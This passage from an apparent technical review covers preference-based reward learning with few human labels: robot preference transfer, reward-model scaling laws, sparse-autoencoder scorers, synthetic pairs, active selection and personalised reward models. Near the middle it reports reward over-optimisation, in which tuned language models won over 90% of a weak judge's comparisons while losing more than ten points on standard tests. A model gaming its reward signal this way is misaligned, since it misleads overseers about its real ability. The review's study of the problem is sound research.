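A sampling schedule also controls which pairs are used in the matching. At the start, 80% of each batch consists of pairs that the autoencoder reconstructs well. This share falls to 40% halfway through training and to zero at the end, so the schedule introduces unfamiliar behaviour to the reward model gradually.

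### Results with no labels on the target task

The researchers collected 100 human comparisons for each source task from students and staff who had some experience with robot manipulation. They tested the method on five Meta-World tasks, two tasks from another robot-arm simulator called Robosuite, and Walker, usually with two or three source tasks. The target tasks had no human labels. At four seconds per comparison, a person would therefore need about 13 to 20 minutes to label the source tasks for one target task.

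According to the paper, PrefO2O learned better policies than PEARL and a method that gets its labels from the language model GPT-4o. It performed as well as or better than agents trained on the true reward or on scripted labels for the target task. The copied labels were also more accurate, but the researchers measured accuracy against the true reward, so the test doesn't show whether people would have agreed with the labels on the target task.

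Hejna and Sadigh's method did poorly in this comparison, even with 100 human labels on the target task, but it had at most 300 source labels for meta-learning. *PrefO2O* puts the original requirement at roughly ten thousand source labels, though the earlier Meta-World experiments used 1.5 million. The result shows that meta-learning fails with very few source labels, but it doesn't show that meta-learning is worse when they are plentiful.

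In a harder test, the source tasks came from one simulator and the target task from the other, with a different robot body. PrefO2O's performance dropped by 5 to 15 percentage points, much less than that of the other transfer methods. Both bodies are robot arms, so the test doesn't cover transfer from an arm to a walking robot. Meta-World targets had only two source tasks in this test instead of three, which may explain part of the drop.

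The drop was surprisingly small. When the new robot's states and actions have a different size, its adapter starts with random weights, so the inherited reward model at first receives scrambled inputs. The first copied labels also depend on these inputs. The paper doesn't report how accuracy changed during this stage.

The ablations on four tasks give a rough idea of which parts matter:

| Part removed | Effect |
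|---|---|
| Latent space (encoder and autoencoder) | slower learning, lower final performance and more variation; the most consistent loss |
| Autoencoder only, or joint training | slower start and somewhat lower final performance |
| Inherited reward model | slower start, but several tasks caught up later |
| Sampling schedule or confidence weights | little change on two easy tasks, larger losses on Walker and on stacking cubes |

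The researchers trained policies in Robosuite and ran them on a Kinova arm. PrefO2O succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts at stacking cubes and 6 of 10 at picking up and placing an object, compared with 2 of 10 and 1 of 10 for PEARL. Over both tasks, that is 13 of 20 against 3 of 20. If the two were equally reliable, a gap this large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. These PrefO2O policies were therefore better on a real arm, but repeated attempts with the same policy don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. The researchers did not test a policy trained with true target labels on the arm.

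### The missing controls

PrefO2O did well against a model trained on true labels, but it began with a trained encoder and reward model, while the other model started from scratch. Hejna and Sadigh had already shown in a control experiment that inherited weights can help by themselves, so the result doesn't show that copied labels are as good as true ones. The PrefO2O paper also doesn't give the number of true labels, so we can't work out how many human answers the copied ones replace.

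The experiments lack a fair comparison for PrefO2O, which would be a model with the same inherited weights and true labels on the target task. If that model learned much faster than PrefO2O, the copied labels would be the weak point. There is also no ablation that keeps the inherited weights and removes the copied labels. PEARL's experiments came closer to these comparisons by mixing between zero and 20 true target labels with the copied ones.

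Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, ran controls of this kind on a related problem. Their labels name a style, such as grasping an object low or high, without ranking one above the other. They trained a network to recognise styles on source tasks, used it to label demonstrations of a target task (with 96.4% accuracy in simulation), and trained the robot on the result. For two kinds of preference, every version started from the same weights:

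| Training on the target task | Followed the requested placement | Followed the requested grasp height |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 88% |
| Demonstrations without labels | 52% | 50% |
| Demonstrations with inferred labels | 83% | 90% |

With the inferred labels shuffled, the robot followed requests about as poorly as it did with no labels, so the gain came from correct labels and not from the inherited weights or the added text. In a separate comparison on a real robot, the robot followed the requested style in 92.5% of attempts with the method and 52.5% without inferred labels, though this comparison did not hold the starting weights fixed. One of these tests transferred a preference for direct or bank shots from air hockey to billiards.

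*PrefO2O* offers two-dimensional plots of its latent space as further evidence of transfer. In these plots, pairs from different tasks mix and pairs with the same preference label group together, which doesn't happen with the raw data. The grouping shows that the representation contains information about which segment won, but not that the reward model ranks segments correctly, since a near-tie and an obvious win can lie side by side.

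The researchers checked what the latent space had learned by drawing a line from the centre of the pairs labelled "second better" to the centre of those labelled "first better". The further along this line a pair lay, the better its first segment did than its second at bringing the gripper closer to the object, taking a straight path and, more weakly, moving smoothly. Almost every arm task requires the gripper to approach something, so a useful baseline would be a rule that always prefers the segment that brings the gripper closer, which might label many pairs correctly without any human answers.

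### Could the matching reverse every label?

Gromov–Wasserstein matching uses only the distances within each set, so it can't distinguish a set from its mirror image. Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, where they used the method to make one simulated robot imitate another. They proved that, under certain conditions, it recovers the best behaviour only up to distance-preserving transformations, including reflections. When a two-legged walker imitated a running cheetah, it learned to move forwards or backwards depending on the random seed.

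For comparisons, the mirror image is the same set of pairs with the two segments swapped in each. Suppose that each latent vector is a single number, which is positive if the first segment is better:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Distances (1–2, 2–3, 1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source pairs | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2, 3, 5 |
| Target pairs | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2, 3, 5 |
| Target pairs, segments swapped | −3 | −1 | 2 | 2, 3, 5 |

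The last two rows have identical distances, so they have the same matching, and each target pair gets the same label whichever segment comes first. But swapping the segments should have reversed the label. If all three labels are right in the second row, all three are wrong in the third, even though the matching cost is zero in both.

The symmetry is exact for $\Delta z$, which changes sign when the segments swap places. It also holds for $e$ if the autoencoder gives opposite inputs opposite vectors, which a neural network needn't do. If the autoencoder spread out the vectors for one answer more than those for the other, on both source and target tasks, the shapes of the two sets would indicate the right direction. But none of the training losses encourages such an imbalance.

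The other parts of the method don't rule out a reversal either. The first factor in the confidence weight measures whether the matched source labels agree with one another, and they agree equally well when all of them are reversed. The second factor and the sampling schedule in the appendix use reconstruction errors, which don't involve labels. The classifier ties positions in the latent space to answers, but the matching ignores absolute positions. The inherited reward model's predictions would conflict with reversed labels at first, but the method has no step that checks for this, and further training would pull the predictions towards those labels.

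Complete reversals can't have been common in PrefO2O's experiments, because its copied labels were accurate and its policies didn't fail. Something probably breaks the symmetry in practice, such as an uneven latent space or the solver's starting point, but the paper doesn't identify it.

The paper reports that PEARL's label accuracy fell to a small fraction of its earlier level when the robot body changed. Guessing between two answers is right about half the time, so an accuracy far below that would suggest reversed labels. But the GPT-4o labels showed the same drop, even though they use no source task and should not depend on which robot the old comparisons came from. The method of measuring accuracy may therefore have contributed to the drop.

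Two simpler methods, neither of which the paper tests, would keep the direction. One is ordinary optimal transport, which would penalise matching a vector of 3 with one of −3, since PrefO2O places source and target pairs in the same space. The classifier could also label target pairs directly, much as Hong and colleagues use their recogniser.

A few human answers on the target task would also show whether the matching has reversed the direction of preference. Suppose that 80% of the copied labels are right when the direction is right, and that people are right 90% of the time. People and copied labels would then agree on 74% of pairs if the direction is right and 26% if it is reversed. Checking whether they agree on most of nine pairs would identify the correct direction about 94% of the time.

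### Choosing a source task

PrefO2O can also work with a single source task, but the results depend on which one. On four Meta-World tasks, some single sources worked nearly as well as several sources, and others did clearly worse. The researchers attribute this to how closely the tasks are related in meaning. They don't offer a way to measure this in advance, so someone without target labels would have to guess which old comparisons are worth reusing.

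*PrefO2O* also excludes target tasks that people judge by qualities absent from every source task. Such qualities can matter even when the tasks are closely related. In the assembly study, one participant had done the mentally demanding steps first in the practice task, so the model predicted they would do the same with the aeroplane. The participant instead left the propeller hub until the end, apparently for fear of breaking the propellers while handling the rest. The practice object had no fragile parts, so its data could not have revealed this preference.

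## Language-model experiments with small sets of preference pairs

When the agent is a language model, labellers compare two whole responses to the same prompt. The reward model takes the prompt and one response as input and outputs a single score, so there is no sum over steps. Its encoder is usually a language model already trained on a large amount of text, with a scoring layer in place of the layer that predicts words. Such an encoder can often distinguish a polite answer from a rude one, or a true statement from a false one, before labellers have compared any responses. Robotics researchers have to build a comparable representation themselves.

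Developers still use large datasets. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 contains about 10,000 pairs, and Nvidia trained the reward model for its Nemotron-Cascade models on 82,000. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses public collections of about 60,000 prompts (UltraFeedback), 80,000 (Skywork) and 272,000 (Tulu 3). If comparing two long answers takes a minute, 80,000 comparisons take more than 1,300 hours. Language models now supply many of the labels instead of people.

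Most of the experiments below also replace people with a gold model, which is a large reward model whose scores the researchers treat as the truth, much like a scripted teacher's. Because its preferences come from a neural network, they may be easier for another network to learn than human preferences.

### The threshold of 2,000 comparisons

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 comparisons, which a 6-billion-parameter "gold" model had labelled. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size had a loss hardly better than guessing. Above that number, larger models improved faster, but they did not need many fewer comparisons to start improving. Gao and colleagues mention that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this last result. Training on the same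 data four times did not help, but using four times as many comparisons did, so the models needed more data rather than more training steps.

Those encoders were GPT-3 models. Reward models built on newer encoders learn from far fewer pairs. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) trained a small scoring network on the output of Llama 3.1 8B and used it to pick the best of 16 responses. The picks had an average gold score of 0.68 after 100 training pairs and 1.43 after 1,000. The tasks and the measure also differ from those of 2022, so better encoders may not be the only reason fewer pairs were needed.

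Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, come closest to repeating the original experiment. They trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each reward model they found the largest improvement in gold score that it could produce by picking the best of $N$ responses, with $N$ up to 8,192. This peak improvement closely followed

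$$a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, the curve explained 99.2% of the variation, which leaves little room for a flat stretch below 2,000. A curve in $\log M$ fitted that model almost as well (99.0%), while growth in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse (80.3%).

Aouad and colleagues derive the curve from a simple argument. Suppose that the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and nobody knows anything about the rest. Even someone who knew the exact reward of every compared response could improve on the average by at most

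$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2M)}$$

This limit is $3.9\sigma$ for 1,000 comparisons and $4.9\sigma$ for 100,000, so a hundredfold increase in labels raises it by only about a quarter. The $d/n$ rate from the mathematical results describes the error in the scores, which can keep falling after the benefit of picking better responses has almost levelled off.

However, the argument leaves out generalisation, which is the purpose of a reward model. If rewards were independent, comparisons would provide no information about new responses to new prompts. Yet Aouad and colleagues tested their models on such responses, and the models did well. The experiment therefore supports the shape of the curve better than it supports the explanation.

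The comparisons also came in groups of 300 per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Most datasets used in practice have one pair per prompt. Six hundred pairs on 600 different prompts might teach a model much more than 600 pairs on two prompts.

### Scorers on frozen activations

If a language model already represents what people care about, training its billions of weights on a few labels may be unnecessary. Researchers can instead freeze the model and train only a small scorer on its activations (the internal vector it computes for a text). With 1,000 human-labelled pairs about helpful and harmless answers, Tao and colleagues got a gold score of 1.43 with the frozen model and 1.49 when they trained the whole model. On summaries of Reddit posts, the frozen model did better, scoring 0.78 against 0.69.

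Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, go further and keep only part of the activations. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of many learned directions, only a few of which are active for any one text. Researchers use these directions to study what a model represents, because many correspond to recognisable ideas. SparseRM works in three steps:

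1. It counts how often each direction is active in preferred and in rejected responses, and keeps the 128 that most favour the preferred ones and the 128 that most favour the rejected ones.
2. It projects the activation vector of a new response onto these directions, which gives 256 numbers.
3. A small network turns the 256 numbers into a score. Training pushes the preferred response's score above the other by at least a fixed margin.

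The researchers trained a separate scorer for each of three tasks, with about 1,000 pairs per task. In two of them the better response was the safer one, and in the third it was the true one. SparseRM was more accurate than most of four other kinds of reward model trained on the same pairs, and it trained less than 1% as many parameters. With Gemma 2 9B as the encoder, the choice of input made little difference to accuracy:

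| Input to the scorer | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of the selected directions | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Projections onto the selected directions (SparseRM) | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| The whole activation vector | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Scorers using random directions came within three points of SparseRM's accuracy, and those using the whole vector matched or slightly beat it. The high accuracy therefore comes mainly from the pretrained model, which already separates safe from harmful answers and true from false ones. Liu and colleagues also made about 2,500 pairs from TruthfulQA's 817 questions. Unless they kept all the pairs for a question together when they split the data, some test questions were also in the training data.

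Liu and colleagues argue that the benefit of the selected directions appears later, when the reward model judges text from the language model being trained. They used each scorer to filter the language model's own answer pairs, then trained the language model on the remaining pairs. The final models scored 79.9, 60.4 and 65.2% on the three tasks with SparseRM, 78.7, 59.5 and 64.9% with the whole vector, and 78.1, 58.9 and 62.0% with no filter. SparseRM's lead over the whole vector is at most 1.2 points. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, a score near 79% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

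To explain this, the paper reports that generated and training texts look more alike in SparseRM's 256 numbers than in the whole vector. But a representation that gave every text nearly the same numbers would make them look even more alike, so similarity alone does not show that the scorer will stay accurate on new text.

### Synthetic pairs from perturbed embeddings

Tao and colleagues keep the frozen encoder and add training pairs without collecting more human labels or generating any text. Their method, LENS, trains a variational autoencoder to compress each response's embedding into 16 numbers and rebuild it from them. An extra loss term pushes the compressed vectors of preferred and rejected responses apart. LENS then adds random noise to the compressed vectors, keeps the most plausible results and decodes them into new embeddings. It pairs the new preferred embeddings with the new rejected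 ones and trains the scorer on both these and the original pairs.

A perturbed pair is useful only if the preference still points the same way. Let $r^*$ be the best scorer the network could learn, $e^+$ and $e^-$ the original embeddings, and $\hat e^+$ and $\hat e^-$ the perturbed ones. Tao and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$r^*(\hat e^+) - r^*(\hat e^-) \;\ge\; r^*(e^+) - r^*(e^-) - O\!\left(\sigma\sqrt{d}\right) - O(\epsilon)$$

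where $\sigma$ is now the size of the noise, $d$ the number of compressed dimensions and $\epsilon$ the largest error in rebuilding an embedding. The order is safe if the original score gap is larger than the two error terms together. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $d = 16$, the values that the researchers used, $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ is 0.4. If the hidden constants were 1 and the rebuilding error 0.1, perturbation could shrink the gap by up to 0.5. A pair with a gap of 2 would keep its order, but one with a gap of 0.3 might not. The guarantee is therefore weakest for pairs of similar quality, where a reward model most needs help.

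The main experiment started with 1,000 human-labelled pairs. The table shows the average gold score of the best of 16 responses, before and after expanding the data eightfold. For the first two rows, a language model wrote new responses and a well-trained reward model labelled them.

| Source of the extra pairs | Helpful and harmless answers | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New text, whole model trained | 1.49 → 1.93 | 0.69 → 1.23 |
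| New text, frozen encoder | 1.43 → 1.73 | 0.78 → 1.11 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 → 1.46 | 0.78 → 0.79 |
| LENS | 1.43 → 2.20 | 0.78 → 1.48 |

It is surprising that LENS outperforms the text methods, because they received thousands of new labels from a good reward model, while LENS received no new information about what anyone prefers. Most of the improvement may come from the autoencoder, which keeps only 16 dimensions and has an extra loss term that makes them separate preferred responses from rejected ones. Training a scorer directly on those 16 numbers, without synthetic pairs, would test this.

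The gold score depended on the amount of noise. With a fourfold expansion, a noise variance of 0.01 gave a score of about 1.96. A variance of 0.001 gave 1.63, probably because the new pairs were too close to the old ones, and a variance of 1 gave 1.51. LENS helped at every dataset size from 100 to 50,000 pairs. With 100 pairs, it raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93, which was a smaller gain than from using 1,000 real pairs without LENS, which gave 1.43.

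### Using the strength of a preference

An ordinary label doesn't show how strong a preference is. Most text datasets contain only one label per pair, so strength can't be estimated from disagreement between annotators either. *ResponseRank* adds outside evidence about strength, such as how many annotators agreed or how quickly someone answered.

The method treats this evidence only as a ranking. It sorts a group of comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order. If $s_j$ is the score gap in favour of the preferred response in the $j$th comparison, the probability of the observed order is

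$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_{l=j}^{k} e^{s_l}}$$

The 1 in the denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero. Ranking it last pushes every real gap to be positive. With a single real comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Suppose four annotators all agree on one pair and split three to one on another. The probabilities are as follows for two candidate reward models:

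| Gap on the unanimous pair | Gap on the split pair | Bradley–Terry | ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

If each pair has one majority label, Bradley–Terry cannot choose between the two models, whereas ResponseRank clearly favours the first.

Response times differ between people, so the method can rank each annotator's answers separately. In simulations with artificial response times, it needed 61 to 83% as much data as Bradley–Terry to get the same result. The researchers then tested it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses to 5,323 prompts, with four annotations per pair. They trained 30 models per method and also evaluated them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the best of four answers.

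Ranking pairs by annotator agreement raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points over ordinary training, and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Using annotators' own labels of whether a preference was slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response time did not help. MultiPref's annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, so the recorded times probably reflect much more than how hard the choice was.

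A control with random strength rankings also beat ordinary training on MultiPref's test set, but not on RewardBench 2. Some of the benefit on MultiPref therefore comes from the loss function, which seems to reduce overfitting, but the benefit on RewardBench 2 requires real information about strength.

The 30% saving is measured in pairs. Each pair has four annotations, so 7,000 pairs require 28,000 answers. This reduces the work for a team that would otherwise collect four answers on each of 10,000 pairs. A team that usually collects one answer per pair might learn more by collecting the 28,000 answers on 28,000 different pairs, but the experiment did not test this.

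### Choosing which responses to compare

Generating responses costs less than collecting human labels, so researchers can create many candidate pairs and ask people to compare only the most useful ones. Researchers disagree about which pairs are most useful to label.

Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing pairs, using frozen embeddings from three language models, two datasets, gold-model labels and five runs per setting. One method, D-optimal selection, looks for pairs that differ in many ways but have no obvious winner. In each round, the program chose 125 to 1,000 pairs from about 20,000 candidates and retrained a small scorer. Scorers trained on pairs chosen by D-optimal selection, or by a variant that takes earlier labels into account, ranked responses best and varied least between runs. Both methods worked better with small batches, which let the program retrain the scorer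 on each set of labels before choosing more pairs.

All eight methods also improved when a pair could contain responses to two different prompts. These comparisons connect scores across prompts, but they may be harder for people to make than for a gold model.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for collecting comparisons on near-ties. Suppose the estimated score gap is 3 ± 2 for one pair of responses and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. A rule that only reduces uncertainty would select the first pair, although its winner is already clear. Their rule selects the second because it divides the uncertainty by the size of the gap, which gives 0.67 for the first pair and 2.5 for the second. They report better results than existing methods on real and synthetic data, but they aim to predict the winner of every pair in the pool, including pairs so close that people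 may not care which response wins.

Melikidze and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They collected responses from 30 language models and had another language model judge the chosen pairs. Two of their selection rules select pairs with large differences in quality. DRTS pairs a response that may be the best with one that may be the worst, and DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap. For each rule, they trained a reward model and tuned a language model with DPO, a method that learns directly from comparisons without a separate reward model. The table shows gains over the untrained starting point, in percentage points.

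| How the rule chose pairs | Reward model, RewardBench 2 | Tuned language model, average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| Most uncertain result (InfoMax) | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Two responses that may be the best (DTS) | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| Likely best against likely worst (DRTS) | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 33.9 | 12.0 |
| Large model against small model (DeltaQwen) | 10.0 | 13.7 |

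Choosing the most uncertain pairs was no better than choosing at random, since the researchers treat differences of less than 2 points on RewardBench 2 as noise. Choosing pairs of two strong answers was worse than choosing at random. DeltaQwen always pairs a response from the same large model with one from the same small model and assumes the large model's response is better. It produced the best language model after tuning but by far the worst reward model, probably because a reward model has to score many kinds of response and these pairs contain only two kinds.

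The number of labels saved also depended on what the pairs were used to train. Language models tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs beat those tuned on 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection, a saving of only a third. On the Skywork prompts, the original pairs, which experts in reward modelling had curated, produced better reward models than any of the automatic rules did.

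Pairs with large gaps may have worked well here because the judge's ratings were coarse. The judge scored each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities, which is enough to tell a good answer from a bad one but not to rank two good ones reliably. The same problem arose with robot clips, where labels on close pairs were mostly noise.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no such benefit from active selection. They tuned four language models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO, collecting new comparisons as training went on. Their active rule picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. It did not consistently beat random choice with any of several judges, and each round took about 20 times as long as with random choice. All candidate responses came from the model in training, whereas Melikidze and colleagues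 drew on 30 models of very different ability. When responses are similar in quality, there may be few large gaps to find.

Active selection did make training more stable in one case. With random pairs and one of the judges, Gemma 2B, the weakest model, lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks because some runs collapsed. It lost nothing with active selection. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, and they used it to tune a language model, not to train a reward model.

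### Subtle differences and heavy optimisation

A reward model can score well on a benchmark even if it can't rank similar responses. If 80% of the pairs in a test have an obvious winner and a model gets 98% of those right, it scores about 88% overall even if it guesses at random on the rest. SparseRM's tests compare safe answers with harmful ones and true answers with false ones, so they provide little evidence of how well it ranks two answers that are both safe and true.

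Close pairs are common when both responses come from the same model, as they do when a developer trains a language model against a reward model. Aouad and colleagues built such pairs and first labeled the response with the higher gold score as the winner every time. When they instead drew the labels at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities, 33.6% of them changed. A pair with a score gap of 0.68 would have its label changed that often, so many pairs were fairly close on the gold model's scale.

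*ResponseRank* proposes measuring the correlation, across many pairs of items, between the true and predicted sizes of the score gap. A model that ranks well but gives every pair the same gap would do badly on it. The measure requires true scores, which exist in simulations but not for human preferences about text. Repeated human judgements on pairs of good answers would be the closest substitute.

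Accuracy on a fixed test set also doesn't show what happens when a language model trains against the reward model. The more strongly the training selects for high scores, the more it favours responses that the reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues measured this by letting a reward model pick the best of $n$ responses and checking the picks with the gold model. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original, the gold score follows

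$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, then falls to 0.8 when $d$ is 4, while the reward model's own score keeps rising. For best-of-$n$ selection, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak is reached by picking the best of about 1,400 responses.

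More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less of this over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out data are equally robust to over-optimisation, whatever their size. If so, a method that improves predictions with few labels should also make the reward model more robust, though a test will show this only if the optimisation is strong enough. LENS has passed only a fairly mild test, because Tao and colleagues picked the best of 16 responses, a divergence of 1.8, whereas Gao and colleagues went up to the best of 60,000, a divergence of about 10.

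The theory of Aouad and colleagues implies that the useful divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a reward model trained on few labels supports less optimisation. In their experiments, they found the best stopping point by looking at the gold scores. A developer without a gold model would need fresh human comparisons to know when to stop.

Experiments by Oh and colleagues show how misleading the training signal can become. When they used DeBERTa, a small and weak model, as the judge, the tuned models often won more than 90% of its comparisons against their starting point. Yet some of these models had lost more than ten points on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

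## Language-model experiments on sharing a latent space across users and domains

A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons learns an average preference. If 60% of users prefer detailed responses and 40% prefer brief ones, it scores detailed responses higher for everybody. Dong and colleagues showed that pooled comparisons can form cycles, which no set of scores can reproduce. A separate reward model for each user would avoid both problems, but few people would make the hundreds or thousands of comparisons each model needs.

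Several methods try to use fewer human comparisons. They learn a latent space from many users, then use a handful of answers from a new user to place that user in it. Another method shares a latent space across domains. It learns from a well-labelled domain, such as English text, and places an unlabelled one, such as Korean text, in the same space.

### PAL and mixtures of shared prototypes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, start from the ideal-point model, which dates from 1950. Each person has an ideal point $a$ and tends to prefer whichever item lies closer to it:

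$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = h\left(\lVert f(x_2) - f(a) \rVert^2 - \lVert f(x_1) - f(a) \rVert^2\right)$$

Here $f$ is a network that places responses in a shared space, and $h$ can be the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model. PAL models every ideal point as a weighted average of $K$ prototypes, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Everyone's comparisons train $f$ and the prototypes, so a new user's answers only have to determine $K$ weights.

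Suppose people judge summaries only by length, and the two prototypes are 40 and 120 words. A user with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 has an ideal length of 100 words and prefers a 90-word summary to a 130-word one. But PAL can't represent someone whose ideal is 200 words. The closest it can get is 120, so it wrongly predicts that this person would choose a 130-word summary over a 200-word one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL fails for users outside the range of the prototypes.

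When $f$ is linear, the score gap is a linear function of the weights, so placing a new user resembles logistic regression with $K$ features. Chen and colleagues prove that the excess loss for new users is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

where $D$ is the size of the original embedding, $N$ the number of training users and $m$ the number of comparisons from each user. The second term supports the claim of label efficiency, because the labels needed from a new user grow with $K$ instead of $D$. The first term is more demanding. With 768 dimensions, a common size for a small text encoder, $D^2$ is about 590,000, so the bound may say little without hundreds of thousands of training users. The constants are loose and the real requirement may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't explain why PAL works with small groups.

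The main experiment on text used summaries of Reddit posts. The users differed only in whether they preferred longer summaries (the majority) or shorter ones (the minority). PAL used two prototypes and ten labels from each new user.

| Method | Accuracy, users in training | Accuracy, new users |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no personalisation | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, a personalised version | 91.0% | 55.3% |
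| PAL, small model on a frozen encoder | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL, encoder also trained | 92.8% | 91.6% |

P-DPO gets 55% because it treats all new users alike and doesn't use their answers. PAL's 36-point lead shows that ten labels help a lot, but not that PAL uses them better than another method would. The task is also easy, since one reliable choice between a long summary and a short one reveals a user's group.

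On a dataset of people's choices between generated images, PAL scored 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for an earlier reward model, and it could beat that model even with a single prototype. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict labelling instructions had made people's answers too uniform. They then added red or blue filters to the images and invented two groups of users with opposite colour preferences. On this version, PAL scored 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a single shared reward model.

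### Inferring a user's latent vector

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces VPL, a method that doesn't use prototypes. VPL trains an encoder that takes several of a user's past comparisons and outputs a Gaussian distribution over a latent vector $z$. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input, so it can score the same response differently for different users. It adapts to a new user from their answers to two to eight survey questions, without further training.

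Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on UF-P-2, a dataset with two simulated types of user. One type always prefers the response that a language model rated more helpful, and the other prefers the one it rated more honest. The researchers removed the pairs on which both types agreed, so a model that ignores the user should score about 50%. With GPT-2 as the encoder, an ordinary reward model scored 49.8% and VPL scored 74.8%. With four types of user, the scores were 53.5% and 61.5%. In simulated control tasks, choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed for the same performance.

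When two user types disagree on every pair, one answer is enough to tell them apart. The test therefore measures whether VPL can identify a type it has already seen, which is easier than learning what a new person wants.

### Why the encoder can collapse

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL often stops using $z$. Its loss shows how this can happen:

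$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\log P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x, z)\right] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid D_u)\,\Vert\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\right)$$

The first term falls when the model predicts the user's choices well. The second penalises differences between a standard bell curve, called the prior, and the encoder's distribution $q$, which depends on the user's comparisons $D_u$. If $q$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in one dimension, the penalty there is $\frac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2)$ before weighting. It is zero only when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$.

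Early in training, $z$ is mostly noise, and the reward model may learn to ignore it. The first term then no longer depends on the encoder, so only the penalty affects it, and the encoder drifts to $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every user. Now $z$ contains no information about the user at all, and the reward model has no reason to start using it. (The collapse that Mu and colleagues warned about in CLARIFY has a different cause, a loss that pulls ambiguous segments together.)

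Training gets stuck in this collapsed state even though a better solution exists. Suppose the encoder gave two user types means of 3 and −3, with $\sigma = 1$. The penalty would be 4.5, which adds only about 0.00001 to the loss at $\beta = 0.000003$, one of the values that Kim and Kim used. If the two types are equally common and disagree about a pair, knowing the user's type could reduce the prediction loss on that pair from 0.69 to almost zero. On UF-P-2, VPL still collapsed completely at a tenth of that $\beta$. Kim and Kim blame noisy feedback, the difficulty of compressing text preferences into one vector, and a reward model that can fit the answers well enough from the prompt and response alone.

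To detect collapse, Kim and Kim invent an opposite user who reverses every answer of the original user. On a simple dataset about pets, a healthy encoder gave the opposite user a mean close to $-\mu$, where $\mu$ is the original user's mean, while a collapsed encoder gave both users the same mean. They also count active units, which are latent dimensions whose mean varies noticeably across the test data, and check whether predictions get worse when they replace $z$ with random noise.

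Their remedy, SPL, makes the reversal part of training by adding the loss

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\right) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\left(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\right)$$

where $\ell = \log \sigma^2$, "swap" marks the opposite user and $\eta$ is a weight. The first part is 1 if the two means point in the same direction and 0 if they point in opposite directions. The second part keeps the uncertainty the same for both users. SPL also allows distributions more complex than a bell curve, and lets $z$ rescale and shift the embedding of each response. With Llama 3.1 8B as the encoder, the results were:

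| Method | UF-P-2 accuracy | UF-P-2 active units | UF-P-4 accuracy | UF-P-4 active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 62.6% | – | 57.4% | – |
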